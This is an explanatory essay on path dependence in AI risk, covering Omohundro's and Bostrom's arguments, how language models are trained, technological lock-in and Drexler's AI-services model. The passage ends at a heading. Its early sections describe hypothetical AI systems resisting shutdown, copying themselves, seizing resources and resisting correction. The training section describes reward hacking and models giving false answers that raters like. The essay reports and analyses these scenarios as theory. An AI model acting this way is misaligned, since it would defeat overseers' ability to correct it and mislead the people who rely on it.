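# Path dependence in assessing AI risks and safety research strategies

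## Two ways of reasoning about AI risk

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the claim that the route by which the technology advances partly determines which risks matter, which safeguards exist and which research is worth doing. K. Eric Drexler made roughly this claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Opponents of this claim hold that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous for much the same reasons however people built it.

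The two sides tend to draw on different evidence. Some comes from abstract models, which are descriptions of a possible AI system that leave out how anyone would build it. The rest comes from the development trajectory, which is the sequence of techniques, systems and uses through which AI has advanced and is advancing.

### The ideal agent

Writers began to worry about advanced AI long before there was any to examine. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, says they therefore started from the intelligent actors they did know, human beings, and stripped away nearly everything specific to humans. This left a rational decision maker with a goal. The approach was sensible at the time because economists had already worked out the mathematics of such a decision maker, and a conclusion about every rational agent would hold whichever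 technology produced advanced AI.

In this literature, an agent is a system that plans and acts over several steps to reach a goal. The term is imprecise, and Drexler reported that researchers who use it all the time admit this. A self-driving car is an agent by his working definition because it has a destination and must plan and react on the way there. A translation program that takes in one string of characters and returns another is not an agent, no matter how much knowledge of chemistry or human motives it uses.

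A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure where its actions will lead weighs the utility of each outcome $o$ by its probability, and picks the action $a$ with the largest total:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

If a chess robot's utility is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, a move that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.6, and the robot will choose it over one with an expected utility of 0.5.

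In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference address, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful machine would behave like this. He started with an example of inconsistent preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up anywhere he likes better. The expected-utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, shows that any agent whose choices satisfy certain conditions, including this kind of consistency, acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro added that a machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to find and fix its own inconsistencies, including those that no rival had yet exploited, and so would move closer to maximising expected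 utility wherever it started. He said he did not care whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The argument depends mostly on that addition, because the theorem's own conditions are easy to satisfy. Drexler pointed out that a system that does nothing satisfies them. So does a system that acts only once, because it has no other action to be inconsistent with.

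The chess robot was Omohundro's own example. A robot can't play chess with its power off, so a sufficiently capable one would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *The basic AI drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

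The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this line of thought into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and writers on AI risk have argued over them since.

The **orthogonality thesis** is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no aim beyond counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not establish which goals are likely, and Bostrom noted that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower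 version, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no physical computer could run.

The **instrumental convergence thesis** is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such means is survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, even if its designers gave it no desire to live. Another is keeping the goal itself unchanged, because an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now. Omohundro had also included acquiring resources (space, time, energy and matter). Bostrom said only that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue such means, and he gave exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others could trust its promises.

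Together, the theses describe a machine that is dangerous without being malicious. High intelligence would not by itself give it goals that people like, and almost any goal would give it reasons to resist correction and gather power. This argument does not depend on who built the machine or what it is made of.

### The technology as it develops

Bostrom described two ways to predict what a superintelligent system would do besides appealing to convergent reasons. One might know who designed it, what they wanted and how competent they were, or one might know that it had inherited its motives from a human template, by which he meant a digital copy of a brain. Both kinds of prediction require knowing where the system came from, which nobody knew in 2012. People now know a good deal about how AI systems are developed, and this is the second source of information that Drexler had in mind.

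Nearly all leading AI systems are based on deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how it works. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. Programmers don't write a rule for recognising faces, and they can't simply read one from the weights afterwards.

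The first and usually largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers accept the cost because the returns on this spending have been fairly regular. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* recounts how several of the company's future founders developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data.

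Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* gives another reason for further training, which is that base models can produce harmful text.

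Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert's simplest case is a thermostat that receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of a target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, though nobody gave it that rule.

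A thermostat's reward is easy to define. A good answer to a question about grief or tax law is not, and learning from human feedback is a way round the difficulty. The standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out, has three steps. Developers first train the base model on examples of questions with good answers. They then ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model's way of choosing answers) that achieves

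$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model $r$. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A model optimized strongly enough for the score may find answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't like. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted.

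In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without the reward model, because a program can check whether a proof step holds or the code runs. Training on these tasks produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, took about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning's share of compute has been growing since.

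Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding software that lets it use a browser, keep notes, run programs and carry on for many steps. The word "agent" therefore fits both the theory and the products, but only in the theory does an agent have a goal by definition. The agent in a product is a network trained to predict human text and then reshaped by reinforcement learning, and it usually receives its task as a sentence from a user. Whether training also leaves it with lasting goals of its own is a factual question that can't be answered from the abstract model.

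Evidence from existing AI systems is also limited, because the systems people fear most have not been built yet and developers may change course. Drexler himself wanted to use current trends both to anchor projections and as the context for imagining breaks from those trends.

### What may depend on the path

Drexler's claim covers three things, and it helps to keep them apart because the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

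*Risks.* A model trained on human ratings may learn to give false answers that raters like, a problem that a chess program with hand-written rules does not have.

*Safeguards.* Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in ordinary prose the character the company wants its Claude models to have. This can work because models that learned from human text can be expected to reason in human concepts. Anthropic found that training on documents about the constitution improved Claude's behaviour.

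In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of short clips. Five years later, after the field had turned to language models, a method developed from theirs helped produce ChatGPT.

A risk may arise only on some paths, or it may exist on all of them but go unnoticed until people encounter a certain kind of system. The second kind of path dependence is weaker, though it can still determine what researchers work on for years. One can also consistently believe that the final danger is the same on every path but that the safeguards differ. Someone with that view would still care a great deal about the path, because it affects which tools are available.

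The path so far runs through six main kinds of system. All but the first rest on deep learning, and the dates mark when each came to prominence:

- **1950s to 1980s, symbolic programs:** programmers wrote the rules by hand, as in early chess programs and expert systems.
- **From 2012, deep learning:** neural networks learned from examples to recognise images and speech.
- **2013 to 2017, game-playing reinforcement learners:** DeepMind's systems learned Atari games, then Go and chess, by trial and error.
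- **From 2019, language models:** GPT-2, GPT-3 (2020) and ChatGPT (2022) learned from text to write and converse.
- **From late 2024, reasoning models:** OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek R1 worked through problems in writing before answering.
- **From 2025, agents at work:** products such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent carried out jobs of many steps with software tools.

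## How technologies become locked in, and whether deep learning did

Every major kind of AI system since 2012 has been based on deep learning. Deep learning may have been the best method, which researchers would eventually have adopted whatever they tried first. Or it may have gained a lead through lucky timing, then attracted money, chips and trained people until no other method could compete. Economists have debated explanations like these since the 1980s, mostly for typewriters, railways and power stations, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI.

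### What history can change

In *Path Dependence* (2006), the social scientist Scott Page complained that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters". He used urns of coloured balls to distinguish several claims that people tend to conflate.

A process is *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened in earlier ones. It is *equilibrium-dependent* if its long-run result, meaning how often each outcome occurs once the process has settled, also depends on earlier events. The settlement of the American West was outcome-dependent but may not have been equilibrium-dependent. Where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, but Page suspects that settlers would eventually have reached California even without a gold strike.

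The simplest of his urns, the Polya urn, starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing maroon, maroon and brown in that order is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{1}{12}$$

and the chance of drawing brown, maroon and maroon is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{4}=\tfrac{1}{12}$$

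Both sequences leave three maroon balls and two brown ones, so the next ball is maroon with probability 3/5 either way. The order of the earlier draws doesn't affect the next one, but their tally has a permanent effect. The proportion of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere, at 80 per cent in one run and 63 per cent in another.

Page reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order of events can matter. He calls the Polya urn "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path-dependent", because what happens next depends only on the collection of past events, not their order. Few other writers are so strict. The Polya urn was the standard example of path dependence in the literature he was criticising, and a technology that wins because of an accidental early lead is path dependent in the ordinary sense. Order matters more in the training of a single model, where developers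 choose which stage comes first.

Page's Balancing Process changes one rule, so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. The chance of maroon on the next draw still depends on the earlier draws. But if the urn gets to 60 per cent maroon, most draws will be maroon, so most of the new balls will be brown and the proportion of maroon will fall back. Every run ends up near half and half, whatever the early draws were.

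Showing that one event influenced the next therefore doesn't establish that history has a lasting effect, since that happens in both urns. One also needs to know whether anything counteracts that influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that recent scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it, such as organised opposition.

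One theorem covers any such process that has a finite number of possible states, has fixed rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, however improbably. Such a process has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened early on. Anyone who thinks an early accident changed technology for good therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. Page allows that a process with very many states may take so long to settle that its long run is irrelevant in practice. This exception matters for AI because a design that dominates for only thirty years may still be in use when the most dangerous systems arrive.

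Path dependence is usually explained by increasing returns, meaning that an option gets more attractive the more people choose it. Page showed that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because, for example, an urn with four colours can be path dependent without them. In this urn, drawing red adds a maroon ball, maroon adds red, green adds brown and brown adds green. Each draw makes a repeat of the same colour less likely, but red and maroon together behave like one colour in a Polya urn, so their joint share can still settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

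Increasing returns aren't sufficient for path dependence because one option's returns may grow so much faster than the others' that it wins every time. Page gives the example of early cars, which ran on petrol, steam or electricity. All three technologies got cheaper with scale, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But electricity couldn't be carried in a can, and most Americans lived in the country, where there was no supply. Page wrote that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would probably win almost every time.

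In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur had used the same case to suggest nearly the opposite. According to Arthur, petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the day and large manufacturers switched. He cited a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and burn no more fuel. Page's reasons count heavily against electric cars but much less against steam cars, because steam cars also carry their fuel in a tank.

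### How a small lead decides a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known model of how this could happen. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

Suppose adopters choose between two technologies, A and B. Each values their favourite at 10 more than the other, and every earlier adoption of a technology makes it worth 2 more to everybody. If A is ahead by $n$ adoptions, its lead adds $2n$ to its value relative to B. At a lead of 5, this equals the 10 by which some adopters prefer B, and we can assume that an undecided adopter goes with the leader. From then on everybody chooses A, including those who would have preferred B, and its lead keeps growing. A is then locked in, meaning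 that it stays ahead because so many people have already adopted it.

Until one side gets 5 ahead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. The contest is therefore the same as a game between two gamblers who start with five chips each and bet one chip at a time on a fair coin. If A's current lead is $x$, the standard results for that game give

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{x+5}{10},\qquad \text{expected further adoptions}=25-x^{2}$$

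Starting from a tie, each technology wins with probability 1/2, and the market locks in after 25 adoptions on average. A lead of 3 adoptions raises the leader's chance to 8/10. Since the two technologies have equally many admirers and equal returns, the lead arises only because a few more of the leader's admirers happened to arrive early, not because the leader is better.

Weaker returns delay lock-in but don't prevent it. If each adoption adds 1 instead of 2, a technology needs a lead of 10, which takes 100 adoptions on average to reach. But Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off.

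Whether a government could change the outcome also depends on timing. When A and B are tied, a subsidy of 2 for everyone who adopts B would raise B's chance of winning from 5/10 to 6/10. Once A is 50 ahead, even people who prefer B get 90 more from A, so the same subsidy has no effect.

The market may also settle on the worse technology. In a variant of the model that the economic historian Douglas Puffert sets out, technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. Each adopter picks A because it is worth more at the time. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

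The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, thought that somebody would usually fix this kind of lock-in. If a company owns B and can foresee how it will develop, it can sell B below cost to early adopters and make the money back later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology, and that adopters considered only what was on offer when they chose. Whether his model fits a real case therefore depends on how much people could foresee and whether anyone stood to gain from promoting the alternative.

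### Keyboards, coal wagons and reactors

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- **Third degree:** the choice is bad and people could have avoided it, because a better and feasible alternative was known, then or later.

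They considered the first two commonplace and doubted that anyone had found a real example of the third.

The typewriter keyboard was the test case for technological lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s partly to stop his machine from jamming. The machine's design soon went out of use, but its QWERTY layout survived. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David explained this by pointing out that typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s was never widely adopted, although David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

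Liebowitz and Margolis traced the claims for Dvorak's keyboard to dubious experiments. The studies they trusted put its advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6 per cent, and Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Puffert accepts their conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained, but points out that they never answered David's argument that typing schools explain how QWERTY first won. So it seems quite likely that QWERTY won because of historical events, and that any mistake was small.

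Page's analysis of the same case suggests that, in other cases, one should look for ways that adopting one option reduces demand for its rivals. The popularity of QWERTY would not have hurt other keyboards if everyone could easily own and learn several. It hurt them because a person who has one typewriter has little use for another. To isolate this effect, Page imagined five buyers, numbered 1 to 5, and two keyboards, Q and Z, at \$5 each. Buyer $i$ values either keyboard at $2i$ dollars, less \$2 for each copy of the other that anyone has bought. If buyers 5, 4 and 3 each buy a Q, nobody will ever pay for a Z. But if buyer 4 buys a Z after buyer 5 buys a Q, then buyer 3 wants neither, buyer 5 adds a Z, and sales stop at one Q and two Zs. Neither keyboard gains anything from its own popularity here, but the early sales still decide the outcome. Limits on money, space, time and attention all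 work this way, because whatever goes to one option is no longer available to another.

British coal wagons were a costlier mistake than the keyboard. Puffert describes how railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, though one historian estimates that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the owners, and a railway that switched to modern wagons would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The old wagons were replaced after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert thinks this may be a case of third-degree path dependence, provided that changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

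The nuclear reactor is the case closest to AI because the choice of design affected public safety. Most power reactors use ordinary water (called light water) to cool the core. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design dominates largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily, although experts considered other designs better. According to Puffert, engineers adapted it from submarine power plants, and it was rushed into civilian use because, during the Cold War, showing the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the best reactor. After that, experience with light water made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Yet gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

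*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further, and blames dependence on light-water reactors for keeping engineers from developing a safer design even after severe accidents. This is harder to show, because the alternatives never received as much engineering as light water did, and Cowan argued only that they may have been superior with equal development. But the case exposes a gap in the reasoning of Liebowitz and Margolis, which relied on someone profiting from the better technology. Much of the benefit of a safer reactor goes to people who live near it rather than to its buyers, so a company has less reason to pay for its development.

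### Graphics chips and the transformer

The idea that AI research might have become locked in, as typing did with the QWERTY keyboard, owes most to Hooker (2020). Her essay *The Hardware Lottery* named cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

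Neural networks seem to have done both. Their basic operation is to multiply a table of weights by a table of inputs. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, and nearly all of these can happen at once because none depends on another's result. Graphics chips can do thousands of operations at a time because they were designed to colour the pixels of video games, whereas ordinary processors do only a few at a time, though very quickly.

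In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, later called AlexNet, on two gaming graphics cards. They entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. It failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The main ideas behind it dated from the 1980s, and the main changes since then were more data and faster chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning began to benefit from advances in graphics hardware.

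The transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, fits these chips better still. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. The networks it replaced were recurrent, which means that they read a sentence one word at a time and couldn't start on the next word until they had finished the last. Most of a graphics chip would sit idle while this went on. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text together, by an operation called attention:

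$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that the network computes from the text, with one row for each token. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a relevance score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a row in $Q$ and $K$, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ blends the information from the tokens in those proportions. Nearly all the computation therefore consists of multiplying tables. A drawback is that doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores.

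Papers disagree about how much of the transformer's success comes from its fit with the hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which promotes a rival design, makes a strong case for the hardware explanation. It calls the transformer the ultimate winner of the graphics-chip era and argues that sheer parallel computing hides how inefficiently it learns from examples. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a more careful case, granting that a good fit with the hardware doesn't make the transformer a bad idea or its rivals better ones. The fit made transformers cheap to train, which attracted more tests, tools and investment. After some years of this, a design can look theoretically inevitable when it was partly convenient. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) gives more credit to the idea itself, arguing that transformers introduced a new principle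 of inference and were not simply deep learning on a larger scale.

Whatever the reasons for deep learning's early success, later decisions about chip design made it harder to replace. Hooker warned that specialised chips would make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". A later post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer-architecture researchers, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at multiplying matrices and a few accompanying operations, and describes any research idea that needs something else as high-risk and unlikely to succeed.

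Chips are only part of what entrenches deep learning. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, stress software and skill. Programmers have put a great deal of work into TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard toolkits for building neural networks, and researchers have spent years developing a feel for what makes such networks work. Someone developing a rival approach, such as a Bayesian method for recognising images (one that reasons explicitly with probabilities), would lack comparable tools, intuitions or colleagues. The first results would probably be poor, and would be weak evidence of how good the method could become.

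Spiking networks have had this kind of trouble since the 1990s. Their units respond only when their inputs change, as neurons in the brain do, and the networks use much less energy than ordinary neural networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li say they were never widely adopted largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same pressures in industry. It notes that the success of current methods created a strong market for the skills that go with them, while research on unproven alternatives is riskier and takes longer to produce results. DeepMind knew of no alternative that came near to competing. Page's constraints apply here too, because a researcher or chip busy with transformers isn't available for anything else. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, where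 models, software frameworks, benchmarks and engineers' habits now reinforce one another.

### Would researchers have got there anyway?

The best-known argument that deep learning would have prevailed without lock-in is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton found the same pattern repeatedly in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, and then a general method that could use more computing power overtook those programs. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods were search and learning, and they won because computation kept getting cheaper.

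The lesson doesn't depend much on graphics chips. Search beat human chess knowledge in 1997 on a machine with special chess chips, and statistical learning was beating hand-written rules for speech before anyone trained large networks on gaming hardware. The lesson is therefore good evidence that some form of learning from data would have won, but much weaker evidence for neural networks and almost no evidence about transformers.

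Independent discoveries also suggest that deep learning's rise didn't depend on any one team. Between about 1970 and the mid-1980s, several people separately worked out backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how much each weight in a network contributed to its error. In 2011, a year before a Toronto team's breakthrough with AlexNet, a group in Lugano, Switzerland, won a traffic-sign recognition contest with similar networks trained on graphics chips. Without AlexNet, the field might have turned to deep learning a year or two later. It's hard to see why it would have taken a different direction, since the chips, the data and the old ideas were available to anyone.

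The chips are a better candidate for a historical accident, since they were developed for video games. But there was also some pressure toward parallel computing apart from games, because single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s and everyone who needed large amounts of arithmetic had to look for ways to do it in parallel.

Different designs can also end up performing about equally well. Convolutional networks, the older design used in AlexNet, scan an image with small filters. Transformers displaced them at the top of the image-recognition rankings. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that convolutional networks became competitive again on large sets of images once researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements that had come in with transformers. Their paper reasonably presents this as a sign of path dependence, because it means the field dropped a working technology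 for no very good reason. But it also means the choice between the two designs made little difference to what the systems could do.

Something similar has happened with language. Mamba, a design from 2023, reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Researchers at Nvidia compared it with transformers in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), using models with about 8 billion weights and the same training data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse when they had to copy or learn from material in the prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chips built for transformers could sideline text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several passes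 instead of writing from left to right. But LLaDA, a text-diffusion model from 2025, is built on a transformer and roughly matched a Llama model of similar size.

All of these rivals are neural networks trained on graphics chips. Their success suggests that, within deep learning, the exact design matters less than the training data and the amount of computing. It doesn't show what a method outside deep learning would have achieved with the same investment, because nobody has made that investment. The network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* shows how strongly existing chips influence new designs. Each of its units computes only from its neighbours, which might suit some future kind of chip, but its inventors kept it an ordinary convolutional network during training so that it would run well on current ones.

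Some incentives also work against lock-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that if the cost of training keeps rising, so does the reward for finding a cheaper alternative, though it says the current approach will probably still attract the vast majority of investment. AI companies are rich, watch each other closely and would profit enormously from a design that did the same work for a tenth of the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to sponsor the better technology in this situation. The fact that nobody has replaced the transformer outright is therefore some evidence that a much better option isn't easy to find.

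The more broadly one describes the winning technology, the less accidental its success looks. Learning from data with a lot of computation would probably have emerged whatever path the field took, and neural networks were a likely form for it once cheap parallel chips existed. The transformer's dominance owes more to timing. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, it looks like first-degree path dependence, or perhaps second-degree, since no one has shown that a better design was known and passed over.

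### Opacity and the demand for computing power

Deep learning networks are opaque, and the most capable ones need huge amounts of computation. Both features matter a great deal for safety.

Some opacity was probably unavoidable, since no person writes the rules that a method learns from a mass of examples. But the degree of opacity depended on choices, and Fishman and Hancox-Li name two that increased it. Researchers stopped preparing inputs by hand, which had meant turning raw data into quantities that people understand. They also began to merge designs from language, vision and other fields into single models, which combine different kinds of information in ways that no one fully understands. Fishman and Hancox-Li add that better techniques for explaining networks might make up for this, but that there is no guarantee.

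AI's heavy use of computation follows from Sutton's argument, since the methods that succeeded were the ones that could use more of it. The type of hardware is more of an accident. AI now depends on vast numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, which governments could count and control. If spiking networks had won the hardware lottery, the leading systems might run on quite different chips and use far less energy.

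Competition is more likely to make designs cheaper than to make them easier to understand. A company that finds a cheaper design has a strong reason to adopt it. A design that was easier to understand but no more capable would have to make up more than a decade of engineering before it could compete, and much of its benefit would go to people other than its owner. The safer reactor had the same problem. Fishman and Hancox-Li say the only way to find out whether any alternative to neural networks would work better is to put similar time and energy into it.

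## Drexler's argument from how AI is developed

Deep learning dominates AI, but people could use it to build either one system that handles any problem and pursues goals over long periods, or many systems that each do a limited job. Most writers on AI risk had pictured the single system. In a series of documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, Drexler argued that AI development was heading towards many limited systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collects those documents. Enough has happened since then to check most of his forecasts.

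### Faster progress without a self-improving machine

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers imagined this as a single agent that rewrites its own program, becomes more capable each time and ends up beyond anyone's control. Drexler accepted that an explosion was possible but thought it would not naturally involve such an agent.

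Drexler started from the fact that AI comes out of research and development, which consists of tasks such as inventing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark (a standard test of ability), searching for better network designs and laying out a chip. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. Anyone who takes advanced AI seriously already expects it to automate human tasks in general, and these include the parts of AI research that people still do. AI should therefore automate those parts one by one, and each step should speed up the work that leads to the next.

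By 2017, researchers had automated small parts of AI research, using reinforcement learning to find better network designs and better procedures for adjusting a network's weights. People still had to define the range of designs a program searched, and Drexler expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But testing those ideas faster would already speed up progress. He therefore treated the automation of AI research as a leading indicator, and thought that focusing too much on full automation would distract people from the effects of partial automation.

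A simple calculation shows how such feedback could become explosive. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of work on the next. The later generations take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never exceeds two years:

$$12+6+3+1.5+\dots=24$$

No real process could continue this way forever, since experiments take time and chips are limited, but a few rounds would be enough to transform the technology. No system has to modify itself, because engineers can use a finished program to help design a better one without changing the program they tested.

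### General ability from bounded services

Drexler called the products of this process AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A single service may be narrow, but people can also automate the development of new services. Given an unfamiliar request, a service that develops other services would work out what the client wanted, ask questions, suggest a design, build it, test it and monitor it in use. Together, the services could then do any task, although no single service could do them all. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and regarded it as a form of general intelligence.

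His main example was again the translation program, which can draw on vast knowledge without being an agent. A program that spent time gathering extra computers or guarding its off switch would be slower and more expensive without translating any better. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency should therefore remove such behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the model in 2019, compared this to engineers optimising a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, neither of which produces a generally capable vehicle.

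Drexler drew part of this argument from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page by noon. An agent has reason to seek survival and resources mainly when its goals extend into the indefinite future, and intelligence alone doesn't give it such goals.

Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. He later wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. The two go together in a person, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then running it with its weights fixed. Such a system could do its job far better than any human while learning nothing. Developers can therefore test a product for safety before release and expect it to stay the same afterwards.

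It might seem that enough services working together would amount to one enormous agent. Drexler replied that a group of rational agents need not behave like a rational agent. Voting gives an easy illustration. Suppose three services each rank three plans:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Each service's ranking is consistent, but two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Majority votes would therefore go in a circle, as Omohundro's traveller does, and no utility function describes the group's choices. A client can also set services against each other, for example by having one propose a plan and another look for its flaws.

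Drexler concluded that open-ended agents would be optional, because services could do anything people might want such an agent to do, with less risk. He expected advanced services to make agents easier to build, and he warned that services could also help criminals, destabilise military affairs and produce addictive applications. But he thought people would have little incentive to hand over control of important decisions. A pilot in a dogfight might have to let a machine act because speed matters. Strategy depends less on speed, and a system that can make an excellent strategic decision can equally well recommend it to a person.

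### Whether one system would do better

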